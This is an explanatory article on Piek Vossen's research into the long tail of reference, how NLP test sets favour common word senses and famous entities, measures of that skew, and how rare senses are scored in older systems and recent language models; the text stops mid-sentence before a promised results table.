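# Piek Vossen on the Long Tail of Reference and Benchmark Bias in NLP

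## What the long tail of reference is and why Vossen's group studied it

Reference is the relation between an expression in a text and the person, place, thing or event it picks out. The name "Ronaldo" in a newspaper refers to one footballer, and the reader has to work out which. Writers mention a few people, places and events very often and all the others rarely. Linguists call the frequent few the head of the distribution and the many rare ones its long tail. Word senses follow much the same pattern, since a word with several senses usually has one that speakers use far more than the rest.

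Between 2016 and 2018, Piek Vossen, Marten Postma and Filip Ilievski of Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam argued that the standard tests in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, covered little beyond the head. A system could do well on them by always assuming the usual meaning, and its score would not show how it handled other meanings. The group developed ways to measure this bias, then built its own test from local news about little-known incidents.

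### The project

Vossen is a linguist and professor of computational lexicology, the study of vocabulary using computers. Vossen founded the university's Computational Linguistics and Text Mining Lab (CLTL) in 2006 and heads it, according to the personal web page *Prof.Dr. Piek Th.J.M. Vossen*. In 2013 Vossen won the Spinoza Prize of the Dutch research council NWO for research on how computers can understand language, according to VU Amsterdam's *NWO Spinoza Prize winner Piek Vossen*. The prize funded the project "Understanding Language by Machines".

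CLTL says in its project description that words and texts are highly ambiguous, yet people do not notice this when they talk in a familiar setting. Language technology at the time treated language as a closed world of relations between words and left out the setting. The project aimed to establish how large this ambiguity is and to model the settings that help people resolve it.

One of its four subprojects, "The borders of ambiguity", continued from DutchSemCor, an earlier collection of Dutch sentences with a sense label on each target word. Ilievski, Postma and Vossen (2016), in *Semantic overfitting*, describe DutchSemCor as a response to collections skewed towards common senses. DutchSemCor has an equal number of examples for every sense, so the worry about rare meanings predated the project. Another subproject treated the interpretation of a text as dependent on a changing world, and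 the 2016 paper took up this side of the problem. A workshop on the long tail also took place on 24 June 2016, according to VU Amsterdam's *2nd Spinoza-workshop “Looking at the Long Tail”*.

### Expressions, meanings and three tasks

The group used "expression" for a word, name or phrase as it appears in a text, and "meaning" for whatever the expression stands for, whether a word sense or a particular entity or event. This use of "meaning" is broader than most philosophers would accept, but it let the group describe several separate research problems in the same terms.

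Expressions and meanings have a many-to-many relation. Ambiguity is the number of meanings one expression can have. Variance is the number of expressions people use for one meaning. For example, a mobile phone is also called a "mobile", a "phone", a "cell phone" and a "cell". Dominance is the share of an expression's occurrences that have its most common meaning. If 90 out of 100 mentions of "Ronaldo" refer to the same player, the name's dominance is 90%.

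Three tasks recur throughout the group's work, and each asks a system to get from expressions to meanings.

- Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. In "the guard locked the cell", the system should choose the room in a prison over the telephone and the unit of body tissue.
- Entity linking is the task of matching a name to the right entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. Postma, Ilievski and Vossen (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 5*, give the example of "Wilmington", which is a city in California, another in North Carolina and a third in Delaware.
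- Event coreference is the task of deciding which expressions, in one or several texts, refer to the same event. One article may report that somebody was "killed" and another may write of an "assault", and the system has to decide whether both describe a single incident.

The tasks differ in how much help a system can get from a list. A dictionary covers most of the word senses that a generation of speakers knows, but no database covers nearly as large a share of the world's people and things. Ilievski and colleagues point out that DBpedia, a large database drawn from Wikipedia, holds only a few of the world's Ronaldos. They also note that events, such as the individual goals a Ronaldo scored, are hardly recorded anywhere except in the texts that mention them.

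### Why reference depends on context and time

Readers cope with all this because they rarely meet an expression without context. Ilievski and colleagues call each text "a unique semantic puzzle" in which ambiguity is small if the reader knows the context and extreme otherwise. In a report on a match that Portugal played in 2016, "Ronaldo" has one plausible referent, but without a date or topic the name could refer to anyone who has ever had it.

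Vossen's group explains the reuse of expressions as a trade-off between vocabulary size and ambiguity. The people of one or a few generations share a language that changes slowly, while the situations they talk about change fast. Coining a new expression for every new thing would force everyone to learn an enormous vocabulary, but using very few expressions would cause constant confusion. In practice, a community settles somewhere in between, reusing its expressions and relying on the shared setting to make clear what they refer to.

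The usual meaning of an expression therefore depends on when it is used. For younger speakers "mobile" now means a telephone, but in the 1980s and 1990s it typically meant a decoration that hangs from the ceiling. Football fans likewise remember two stars called Ronaldo, first the Brazilian striker and later the Portuguese player. Both older meanings are still available, and a writer in 2016 could use "Ronaldo" for the Brazilian and be understood. But people now use the expressions for these meanings less often than they used to.

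Popularity affects variance too. As mobile phones spread, people found more and shorter ways to refer to them, including "cell". A writer who means the room in a prison now does better to write "prison cell" unless the context makes that clear. The head and the long tail therefore depend on the community and the period, and some of the expectations a system learns from one decade's texts will be wrong for another's.

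### The argument against the tests

A test set for any of the three tasks is a sample of texts in which people have marked the right answers by hand. The work is slow, so the samples are small, and research groups made them separately for each task. Postma and colleagues argue that any sample of text covers only a small set of meanings, mostly those that were popular when the texts appeared. A larger sample of the same kind would add more rare meanings but leave the proportions roughly the same. In 2016 the group measured thirteen existing datasets and found that, on average, about 90% of occurrences belonged to the dominant meaning.

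A system can score well on such a test by guessing. Suppose a test has 100 sentences with the name "Ronaldo", 90 about the Portuguese player and 10 about the Brazilian, and a program always answers "the Portuguese player" without analysing the sentence. It is right in 90% of the sentences. This figure is a micro average, an average over all occurrences, so common cases weigh most. A macro average scores each distinct case separately and gives every case the same weight, however rare. The program scores 100% on the Portuguese player and 0% on the Brazilian, so its macro average over the two players is 50%. The macro average depends on what counts as a case. If it were taken over names instead of players, "Ronaldo" would be a single case and the program would score 90% again.

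Researchers often report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the system finds). F1 lies between the two, closer to the lower one. For the Portuguese player, the program has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 95%. Its F1 for the Brazilian is zero because it never finds him. A single F1 for the whole test hides this difference, and in a real test with thousands of names and words, the ten sentences about the Brazilian barely affect the score.

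The group calls the result semantic overfitting. In machine learning, a system overfits when it adapts so closely to the examples it has seen that it does badly on new ones. In semantic overfitting, tests and the systems that researchers tune on them fit the popular meanings of one period too closely. The group concluded that the remedy was a test on which the usual guess fails. It tried to build one with SemEval-2018 Task 5, part of a yearly series of shared tests for systems that analyse meaning.

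Ilievski and colleagues consider the objection that a skewed test may simply reflect the skew in the news. If nine in ten mentions of a name in the news concern the same person, a test with that proportion predicts quite accurately how often a system will be right about the news. They reply that such a test never requires a system to move from one situation to another. That seems correct, but it only partly answers the objection. The average score may be the right measure for somebody processing this year's national news, but it is a poor guide for somebody working with old archives, local papers, or records about people who are not famous.

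The argument also needs empirical evidence, because a high average on a skewed test is compatible with failure on rare meanings but does not prove it. A system that scores 90% might make mistakes at the same rate on common and rare meanings, and finding out requires scoring the two separately.

### The exception for events

In *Don't Annotate, but Validate* (2018), Vossen, Ilievski and colleagues argued that nearly all news events are rare, so they lack the usual distribution in which a few items dominate and a long tail follows. Newspapers return to popular people and places for years, but they cover most events only very briefly, with a few exceptions such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

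Events are also harder to tell apart than people. Languages have few words for naming events, so one word such as "shooting" refers to a vast number of incidents. Writers can frame the same event in many ways, which raises variance. And each event has its own participants, place and time, so a system can apply little of what it learned about one event to the next.

If no event dominates the news at large, a system cannot succeed by guessing the famous one, so the weakness of event tests must have another source. Vossen and colleagues attribute it to sampling. The Event Coreference Bank, a collection of 482 news articles, contains eight articles about one murder and none about any other. A program that treats every "murder" in the collection as the same murder is therefore almost always right, but it would fail on a year of real news, where the word refers to thousands of separate crimes.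 The shortcut works mainly because the collection is too small and too varied in topic to contain two events that a system could confuse, rather than because one event is famous.

Tests of names and word senses therefore need more of the rare meanings, while tests of events, which are nearly all rare anyway, need many similar events side by side. Postma and colleagues use "long-tail events" to mean incidents that received little media coverage, and their questions concern sets of such incidents that resemble one another in type, place or date.

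### Vossen on ChatGPT

Vossen has since described the errors of chatbots based on large language models in terms that recall the earlier work. In an undated episode of VU Amsterdam's podcast *Never Write Again?*, recorded after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Vossen explained that such a model keeps no index of the facts in its training text. It generalises over that text and produces whatever fits conceptually. If it had been trained on many stories in which people board a tram left leg first, it would add that detail to a new story unprompted. The word it selects may be the best fit with all its training text and still have nothing to do with what the user asked. Vossen thought the models much more dependable when the user supplies the necessary information in the question, such as a text to summarise.

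A program that fills gaps with what is typical will tend to be right about the head and wrong about the tail, so Vossen's account fits the group's argument well. He did not make that connection in the interview, though, where he was explaining a mechanism to a general audience and reported no measurements.

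## How to measure whether a test set favors common meanings

Anyone who has a test set's answer key can check how skewed the set is before running a system on it. Ilievski and colleagues defined eleven measures for this. Most need only the annotated texts, but a few also need a dictionary or a record of what people were looking up when the texts appeared. The four measures below describe the meanings of a given expression. The group also defined a reverse version of each, which describes the expressions people use for a given meaning and gives the corresponding figure for variance.

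### Four measures, worked through for "horse"

For a single expression, let k be the number of meanings it has in the test set, p₁ to pₖ the shares of its occurrences with each meaning, and K the number of meanings a dictionary lists for it.

- Observed ambiguity = k
- Dominance = the largest of p₁ … pₖ
- Normalised entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k
- Ratio of observed to dictionary ambiguity = k / K

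The value for a whole test set is the plain average over its different expressions. For instance, mean observed ambiguity is the sum of the k values divided by the number of different expressions.

The paper's example is "horse", which can mean the animal or the chess piece also called a knight. Suppose the word occurs 100 times in a test set, 80 times for the chess piece and 20 for the animal. Its observed ambiguity is 2 and its dominance is 0.8. Its entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72, and dividing by log₂ 2, which is 1, leaves it unchanged.

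Entropy measures how evenly the occurrences are spread over the meanings. It is 1 when all meanings are equally frequent and approaches 0 as one meaning comes to account for nearly all occurrences. (With a single meaning the formula divides zero by zero, and the sensible value is 0.) Unlike dominance, entropy also depends on how the occurrences are split among the less common meanings. Two words whose three meanings are split 80, 10 and 10% and 80, 19 and 1% have the same dominance, but their entropies are 0.58 and 0.49. Entropy does not measure difficulty, though. The 80–10–10 word has a lower entropy than "horse" despite having an extra meaning, because the formula divides by log₂ k.

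To illustrate the ratio, the authors imagine a different test set in which "horse" always means the chess piece. This uses one of the four senses they count in WordNet, a database of English word senses, so the ratio is 0.25. In the test set with 80 chess pieces and 20 animals, which uses two of the senses, it would be 0.5.

### Popularity when the text appeared

Unlike these measures, the average time-anchored rank shows whether the most common meaning in a test was also the most popular one in the world at the time. For each ambiguous name in a document, one ranks the entities it could refer to by their popularity when the document appeared. The measure is the average rank of the right answers. A value of 1 means that the right answer was always the most popular candidate.

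A rank does not show how far ahead the most popular candidate was. In July 2014 the United States men's football team was much more popular than the women's team, but in May 2015 Tesla the carmaker was only slightly more popular than Nikola Tesla the inventor. The group therefore added a second measure, the right answer's share of all the candidates' combined usage.

### The audit of thirteen datasets

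Ilievski and colleagues applied the measures to thirteen English datasets for five tasks, including semantic role labelling and entity coreference. Semantic role labelling means working out who did what to whom, although the audit looked only at verb senses. Entity coreference is like event coreference, but for people and things.

| Task | Datasets | Mean ambiguity | Mean dominance | Mean entropy |
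|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense disambiguation | Five Senseval and SemEval sets | 1.10–1.25 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.10–0.14 |
| Semantic role labelling | CoNLL-2004 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Entity linking | AIDA test B, WES2015, MEANTIME | 1.06–1.19 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Entity coreference | QuizBowl | 1.59 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Event coreference | Event Coreference Bank (ECB) | 1.61 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
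| Event coreference | ECB+ | 2.09 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Event coreference | TAC KBP 2015 | 4.97 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

In the tests of word senses and names, most expressions had only one meaning throughout. For words with at least two senses in WordNet, the ratio of observed to dictionary ambiguity in the word-sense sets was only 0.20 to 0.26. The event sets were less uniform. In TAC KBP 2015, a collection from a shared task on events, an expression referred to nearly five different events on average.

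### How far the figures support the conclusions

The authors say that the dominant meaning typically accounts for about 90% of occurrences in any of the datasets. This works as a summary of all thirteen, which average 92%, but it does not fit TAC KBP, where the figure is 69%, and ECB+ is also slightly below 90%.

The word "occurrences" is also misleading, because the measure averages over expressions. Suppose a test set has one word that occurs 100 times, split evenly between two senses, and nine words that occur once each. Mean dominance is 0.95, because the first word has a dominance of 0.5 and the other nine have a dominance of 1. But only 59 of the 109 occurrences, or 54%, have the dominant sense of their word.

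So a dominance of 0.95 does not mean that a program that always chooses a word's most frequent sense would score 95%. The paper reports that this method scores around 65% on four of the five word-sense sets and 55% on the fifth, which covered a specialised domain. Such a program normally takes the most frequent sense from other texts, and that sense is not always the most common one in the test.

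Small test sets also lower the ratio. A word that occurs once can show only one meaning, so if the dictionary lists four senses, its ratio cannot exceed 0.25. The word-sense sets contained only about 500 to 2,500 test items each, spread over many words. Their size therefore explains some of the missing 74 to 80%, since even a balanced sample that small would miss many senses. The authors acknowledge that averaging blurs distinctions and call for further measures that account for dataset size and outliers. Until then, the safest comparisons are between sets of similar size, or between words that occur often enough to show several senses.

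The evidence on popularity is even weaker, because the group could calculate time-anchored ranks for only two of the thirteen datasets, both for entity linking. It used Wikipedia's lists of entities that share a name and its page views for the month of each document. The average rank was 1.51 in MEANTIME and 1.92 in WES2015, and the right answer had 51% and 53% of all the candidates' views, respectively. These figures suggest that the two datasets favour popular entities, but an average of 1.9 could come from nine names at rank 1 and a tenth at rank 10, or from a much more even spread. The figures are not enough to support the paper's general conclusion that existing datasets favour whatever was popular when people made them.

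The TAC KBP figures also need some caution. The group could not obtain the test data, so it measured the training data instead. Vossen and colleagues also list TAC KBP among the collections that link mentions of an event only within a single document. An attack reported in two articles may therefore count as two events, which would inflate the measured ambiguity.

### One murder in the Event Coreference Bank

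The Event Coreference Bank has eight articles on a single murder, so the word "murder" has an ambiguity of 1 and an entropy of 0. These measures show that ambiguity is low, but not how unrealistic that is. An auditor can use WordNet to see which senses of "horse" a test has left out, but for events has to find out separately how many murders there would be in a real stream of news.

Agata Cybulska and Vossen noticed the problem two years before the audit. In *Using a sledgehammer to crack a nut?* (2014), they found that the collection mostly covers one main event per topic, so they added 502 articles about other events of the same types to make ECB+. The additions raised mean ambiguity from 1.61 to 2.09. Vossen and colleagues later judged the increase slight and noted that annotators had marked only 1.8 sentences per article on average.

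ECB+ is still the standard test for coreference across documents. Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026) report in *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* that researchers have built, trained and tested most systems on ECB+ alone. They count 86 subtopics in 43 topics, with each subtopic built around one event. With only two events per topic, a system resolving a mention of a "murder" has few other murders to confuse it with.

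Zhukova and colleagues also measured the ambiguity of twelve coreference datasets as the average number of events or entities that share the same main word, excluding any mentioned only once. ECB+ ranked eighth with 2.22, and the Gun Violence Corpus, which Vossen's group published in 2018, ranked first with 16.48. A test set can evidently be far more ambiguous than ECB+ if its makers gather many incidents of one kind.

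### Whether a skewed test is a fair one

The audit lends some support to the objection that a skewed test mirrors real use. Ilievski and colleagues chose datasets of running text because they considered these the most natural record of how expressions and meanings go together. The skew they measured may therefore come mostly from ordinary writing. They did not apply the same measures to a large body of unselected text from the same years, which they would have needed to do to show that the tests exaggerate the skew.

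They reply that such a test never makes a system shift from one situation to another. That reply depends on a different finding, that the datasets for word senses and verb senses mostly come from one period, and some from the same source collection. A system tuned on one of these datasets and tested on another is therefore rarely tested on a word whose usual meaning has changed, even if each dataset is a faithful sample of its own time.

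The group proposed using the measures to specify new tests. A researcher could request, for example, texts from the 1990s with labelled senses and names, in which ambiguity and variance are both between 1.2 and 1.4. To gather enough material, the researcher would first sort existing labelled texts by period and note the dominant meaning of each expression. They would then use date, topic or metadata to find documents that probably use the expression in another meaning, and label every occurrence in those documents with that meaning. People would correct the labels where necessary. In case this took too much work, the group suggested a test based on questions about events, and they later took that approach.

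In *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026) make the opposite complaint about tests of word sense induction, the task of sorting a word's occurrences by sense without a dictionary. They object that popular tests contain too many words with several senses and too few with only one, although words with one sense are very common in real text. In the SemEval-2013 test, most words have exactly 100 examples, which no natural text would produce. A system tuned on such material never has to recognize that a word has only one sense. Mosolova and colleagues therefore drew a new test from SemCor, an older collection with labelled senses, and kept the original frequencies, so words occur from twice to several hundred times.

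Both complaints can be right, because a natural sample predicts everyday performance, while an adjusted one can show whether a system is able to recognise a less common meaning at all.

### What current benchmarks contain

The standard tests of English word senses have changed little since the audit. According to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), researchers still mostly use a 2017 framework that combines five tests from the Senseval and SemEval series. Philippov and colleagues released a corrected version with 211 labels changed and 56 items removed. Better labels make the scores more trustworthy, but the sentences and the selection of senses in them are largely the same.

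*Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) compares entity-linking datasets by how often Wikipedia links to the entities in them. AIDA, a widely used set of Reuters news stories from 1996 and 1997, leans towards entities with many links. The paper's own dataset, MHERCL, comes from nineteenth-century music periodicals, and its entities mostly have between 10 and 1,000 links. HIPE-2020, which comes from historical newspapers, has one cluster of entities around 100 links and another above 10,000, so the names in old texts are not necessarily mostly obscure.

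The comparison leaves out every name without an entry in the knowledge base, which is 30% of the names in MHERCL and 40% in HIPE-2020. These names are probably among the most obscure, so both sets likely contain more of the long tail than the link counts indicate. The counts come from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia, so they measure how prominent an entity was in 2022, not how well readers knew it when the text appeared.

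A more direct check is how often the most popular candidate is the right one. *CADEL* (2026), a collection of Japanese administrative web pages, includes this test for names that have an exact match in the knowledge base Wikidata. Picking at random among the entries with the same name is right in 55.5% of cases, so many names have few or no other candidates. Picking the most popular entry, by either of two rough indicators, is right in 69.3 to 75.5% of cases. The remaining cases include names for which the search never found the right entry, so not all of them are rare meanings.

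Some newer benchmarks include rare entities but remove the ambiguity. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, test what language models know about 10,000 randomly drawn Wikipedia subjects. They criticise ordinary question sets for covering only what their makers thought to ask, a problem that random sampling avoids. But they excluded subjects with short articles, as well as names that a language model rated as too ambiguous. Excluding ambiguous names makes sense for a test of knowledge, since they would make the answers hard to check, but it also means that a model never has to work out which of several namesakes a text is about.

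Broader claims about the tests used for large language models have less evidence behind them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests such as MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, favour well-known facts because such questions often come from standard exams and Wikipedia trivia. This is plausible, but the paper infers what the tests contain from where the questions come from. A count of the well-known facts in them would be stronger evidence.

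Any such count also depends on how one defines "rare". *Think Before You Link* (2026) applied several measures of rarity to the same entity-linking data and took the lowest 5% on each. On average, the resulting groups shared only 37% of their entities, and some pairs shared as little as 10%. An entity can have many page views but few connections in the knowledge base, so a benchmark that looks balanced by page views may still leave out entities that are rare in other ways.

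## How to score rare word senses and little-known entities separately

Suppose a name occurs 100 times in a test set, 90 times for a famous bearer and twice for each of five others. A program that always chooses the famous bearer is right 90% of the time, but its average recall per bearer is only 17%, because it never finds the other five.

Now suppose another program uses the context and gets 81 of the 90 mentions of the famous bearer and 8 of the 10 others right. It scores 89% overall, one point less than the program that guesses, so a researcher who looked only at the overall score would prefer the one that guesses. But the program that uses context has an average recall per bearer of 82%.

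However, the average per bearer is reliable only if the test has a good number of rare cases. Each of the lesser-known people here has only two mentions, so one more right answer raises the average by 8 points. Reporting the scores for common and rare meanings side by side (90% and 80% here, against 100% and 0% for the guesser) also helps, because very different pairs of scores can produce the same average.

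### Frequent and rare word senses

Word-sense evaluations usually score test items whose right answer is the word's most frequent sense separately from all other items. *More is not always better* (Postma, Izquierdo Bevia and Vossen, 2016) reports that systems on the SemEval-2013 test averaged about 80% on the most frequent senses and barely 20% on the rare ones. The frequent group in this kind of analysis includes words with only one sense, which are easy to get right, so the gap for ambiguous words was probably somewhat smaller.

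A system can fail on a rare sense in two ways. It may default to the most frequent sense, or it may correctly reject that sense and then pick the wrong one from the rest. Also in 2016, Postma, Izquierdo and colleagues estimated how much the first error alone lowered performance, in *Addressing the MFS Bias in WSD Systems* (MFS stands for most frequent sense and WSD for word sense disambiguation). They used UKB, a system that relies on the network of relations between senses in WordNet and needs no labelled training texts. Wherever UKB had wrongly chosen the most frequent sense, they replaced its answer with the rare sense it ranked highest. This simulates a system that avoids the most frequent sense whenever it is wrong.

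Recall on rare senses rose from 25% to 57%, and overall recall from 66% to 78%. A bias toward frequent senses was therefore a large part of the problem, but UKB still got 43% of the rare senses wrong. The experiment slightly overstates the system's ability, because when a word has only two senses, ruling out the frequent one leaves only the right answer.

To see how much of this gain was achievable, the group trained a classifier to predict whether a word was used in a rare sense, based on information such as its number of senses, its subject area and the system's confidence in the most frequent sense. When the classifier predicted a rare sense but the system had chosen the most frequent one, the system's second choice was used instead. The group tested this on UKB and on IMS ("It Makes Sense"), which learns from labelled examples.

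| System and test | Recall on rare senses, before → after | Overall recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| UKB, SemEval-2013 | 25.3 → 36.3 | 65.9 → 66.1 |
| IMS, SemEval-2013 | 20.9 → 31.5 | 60.6 → 59.4 |
| UKB, SemEval-2015 | 20.8 → 27.3 | 67.1 → 68.1 |
| IMS, SemEval-2015 | 17.3 → 23.5 | 65.8 → 63.6 |

The average gain on rare senses was 8.6 points. UKB's overall recall rose slightly, while IMS's fell by about one to two points. An overall score can hide large changes on rare senses. On SemEval-2013, UKB gained 11 points on rare senses but did somewhat worse on frequent ones, and its overall score rose by only 0.2 points.

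### Changing the training data

*More is not always better* looked for the cause in the training data. Postma, Izquierdo Bevia and Vossen trained IMS on different mixtures of labelled text and tested each version on the 1,644 nouns of SemEval-2013, 609 of which had a rare sense. They started with SemCor and added examples from WordNet's definitions and Wikipedia.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Frequent senses | Rare senses | Mean of the two groups |
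|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCor alone | 65.6 | 95.6 | 14.8 | 55.2 |
| SemCor and all Wikipedia examples | 69.3 | 92.8 | 29.4 | 61.1 |
| SemCor and only the rare-sense examples from both sources | 62.0 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 59.1 |
| Examples in the same proportions as the test | 86.8 | 96.5 | 70.3 | 83.4 |

Adding only rare-sense examples more than tripled the score on rare senses but lowered the score on frequent ones by 25 points. This version ranks below the one trained on SemCor alone by overall accuracy, but above it by the mean of the rare-sense and frequent-sense scores.

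The source of the examples also mattered. The automatically collected Wikipedia examples raised overall accuracy by 3.7 points, while the hand-labelled definitions added only 1.2. Postma and colleagues suspected this was because the Wikipedia text was closer to the test in date and style, whereas SemCor's texts go back to 1961. This explanation fits their wider argument about tests and systems tied to one period, although they did not vary date and style separately.

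The 86.8% is a ceiling for IMS rather than the result of a usable method, because the group took the sense proportions from the test's answer key. Only 41.4% of the words occurred in more than one sense in the test, so for most words nearly all the training examples had the one correct sense. The group kept one example of every other sense to leave the system some choice. When it kept five of each, accuracy dropped to 82.0%. The experiment shows that knowing the right proportions helps a great deal, but it does not show how to find them for a new text.

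### Names with several bearers

Entity linking needs a slightly different split, because a little-known entity can have a name that no other entity shares. Ilievski, Vossen and Schlobach (2018), in *Systematic Study of Long Tail Phenomena in Entity Linking*, examined ambiguity, frequency and popularity together. They used AIDA, with 34,929 mentions, and two smaller English collections, Reuters-128 and RSS-500, with 1,880 mentions between them. They ran three publicly available systems: AGDISTIS MAG, DBpedia Spotlight and WAT.

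Only 508 of the 7,545 different expressions, or 6.73%, referred to more than one entity in the data. The systems' F1 on these ambiguous expressions was 6 to 14 points below their overall F1. Their macro-averaged F1 was lower, at 0.44 to 0.52 overall and 0.14 to 0.34 on the ambiguous expressions.

The study also sorted the expressions by normalised entropy, which measures how evenly mentions are spread over meanings. F1 was 20 to 40 points lower for the most evenly divided names than for the most skewed. A program that always chose a name's most frequent bearer would show a similar drop by arithmetic alone, and the systems' results followed much the same curve. When Ilievski and colleagues counted each pairing of a name and a bearer only once, the scores for skewed and even names were much closer. This supports their conclusion that the high scores on skewed names came largely from the frequent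 bearers.

An entity's popularity alone was a weak predictor of how well systems linked it. The group measured popularity with PageRank, which rates an entity by the links to it. Its rank correlation with F1, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was between 0.14 and 0.32 for all names and between 0.31 and 0.42 for ambiguous names. This makes sense, since an obscure company with a unique name is easy to link, and popularity matters most when several entities share a name. The hardest cases were therefore rare entities with highly ambiguous names. For example, "World Cup" referred to twelve different entities in the data, from the 1998 football tournament to a speed-skating competition.

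The study ends with three recommendations:

- Makers of a dataset should publish its ambiguity, variance, frequency and popularity, along with the score a program gets by always choosing the most frequent answer.
- Evaluators should score head and tail cases separately as well as together, and use macro F1 to reduce the weight of frequent cases.
- Developers should state which of a system's rules of thumb serve which cases, and how far its training data favour the head or the tail of the target dataset.

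All three take little work compared with labelling new texts. CLTL has published the code for the study and the outputs of the three systems, so others can repeat the analysis without buying the AIDA texts.

The figures have three limits. The group estimated ambiguity from the same collections it was testing, so "John Smith" counts as unambiguous if it refers to only one person there, even though a system has to choose among all the John Smiths in its knowledge base. The true share of ambiguous names is therefore higher than 6.73%. The study also left out names with no entry in the knowledge base. It cites an estimate that about half the people mentioned in news articles have no Wikipedia page, so the figures omit much of the tail. Some of the results for the rarest bearers of a name are also based on only a few mentions.

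*Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (Provatorova, Bhargav and colleagues, 2021) introduced a larger test called ShadowLink, built from 904 names that each have a more common and a less common bearer. The best F1 among eight systems was 0.57 for the more common bearers and 0.35 for the less common ones, while two people who checked a sample of clear cases scored about 0.95 on both. On little-known entities with mostly unambiguous names, the best system reached 0.93, which confirms that rarity is much less of a problem when an entity has no famous namesake.

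Older tests such as AIDA are not enough because they can fail to reveal a linker's main strength. In *Focusing on Context is NICE*, Provatorova, Tedeschi and colleagues (2022) designed a linker to rely on context instead of popularity. It beat the other systems on both the common and the overshadowed bearers in ShadowLink. But it scored considerably below several of them on AIDA, partly because the group had tuned one component to overshadowed names and partly because the system had fewer surrounding expressions to use as clues.

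### Current models on rare senses

Results for large language models also need to separate resolving a reference from recalling a fact. In the sentence "Michael Jordan published a paper on machine learning", the topic of the paper suggests that the name refers to the scientist, not the basketball player. A model that picks the basketball player has failed to resolve the reference. If someone asks where the scientist studied without supplying a text, the model has to recall the answer from its training. A model may link the name in the sentence to the scientist correctly without knowing where he studied.

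Tests of word senses supply the sentence and a list of possible senses, so they measure the ability to resolve a reference. In the 2026 comparison by Philippov and colleagues, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, chose the right sense in 95.6% of cases. Always choosing the first sense in WordNet, which lists senses by frequency, was right in 61.6% of cases, so the other 38.4% had a rarer sense. Even if all of GPT-5.5's errors fell on these rarer senses, it would have been right on about 88% of them.

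This is a worst-case calculation, but the corrected labels favour the models somewhat. The reviewers looked only at labels that GPT-5.5 disputed, so every change moved a label towards a sense that at least one version of the model preferred. On the uncorrected labels, GPT-5.5 scored 91.8% and the first-sense rule 61.3%, which still puts the model at about 79% or better on rarer senses. The 2016 systems scored 15 to 25% on those senses. The test is not identical to the one from 2013, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

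The models were not simply relying on the order of the list either. When Philippov and colleagues shuffled the senses for five models, so that the first option was right in only 25.2% of cases, accuracy fell by an average of 0.23 points.

Many of the remaining errors involve fine distinctions between senses. The top three models scored only 65 to 68% on 307 disputed items that the reviewers kept, but professional lexicographers often disagreed about the disputed items too. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the models' scores on the full test rose to nearly 99%.

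Many of these senses are also not very rare. Postma and colleagues found that about 90% of the right answers in SemEval-2013, and about 80% in SemEval-2015, were among the first three senses in WordNet. A high score on all senses but the first therefore mostly reflects performance on second and third senses, and is weaker evidence of performance on obscure ones. *Inspicio* (2026), a paper on finding word senses in historical languages, concludes from earlier studies that even the strongest systems are imperfect on rare or subtle senses. But those studies date from 2023 to 2025, and the strongest model it names is GPT-4o.

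The newer work also suggests that bad labels caused part of the weakness seen in 2016. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, which reduced the share of first senses from 73.7% to 68.1%. They then retrained three older systems on the new labels without changing anything else. The systems gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on test items with a rarer sense and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on first senses. Overall, they gained only 2.4 to 3.4 points on the standard test, and that figure alone doesn't show that the improvement came from rarer senses.

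In a small experiment, *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2, an early language model much weaker than current ones, on "may", which can express possibility or permission, and "must", which can express an obligation or a conclusion. In sentences without enough context to decide, GPT-2 scored 99% on the more common meaning of each word, but 26% on "may" for permission and 8% on "must" for a conclusion. With helpful context, it scored 95 to 97% on all four meanings. The low scores therefore show which meaning GPT-2 defaults to when context is lacking, not an inability to use context to recognise the rarer one.

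### Ambiguous names and popular answers

The evidence on names is more limited. Graciotti and colleagues found in 2025 that GENRE and mGENRE tended to favour popular entities in historical texts. Both are specialised entity linkers that work by generating the entity's name, and both predate current chatbots.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tests 22 language models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed considerably when the researchers kept the questions the same but varied how well known the wrong options were. In the hardest condition, the correlation between the popularity of a model's choice and its correctness was −0.89. That figure partly reflects the design, since a popular choice is more likely to be wrong when the wrong options are famous. The changes in accuracy are better evidence that fame draws models towards wrong answers.

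But the options in such a question are different entities and need not share a name. A model may pick the famous one because it has not learned the right answer, even if it could easily tell two namesakes apart in a text. Neither study establishes how well a 2026 model handles a report about the lesser-known of two people with the same name. A ShadowLink-style comparison that scores the two people separately would be a much more direct test.

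### Recalling little-known facts

Researchers have measured how well models recall rare facts in more detail, partly because ordinary questions have become too easy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that the leading models increasingly give the same answers to common factual questions, so these questions no longer distinguish well between models.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the part of the article leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without that passage. The questions used different wordings and ran in both directions, for example from a band to its first venue and from the venue to the band. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the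 facts, but the strongest models failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of them.

The gap between popular and rare facts was mostly one of recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

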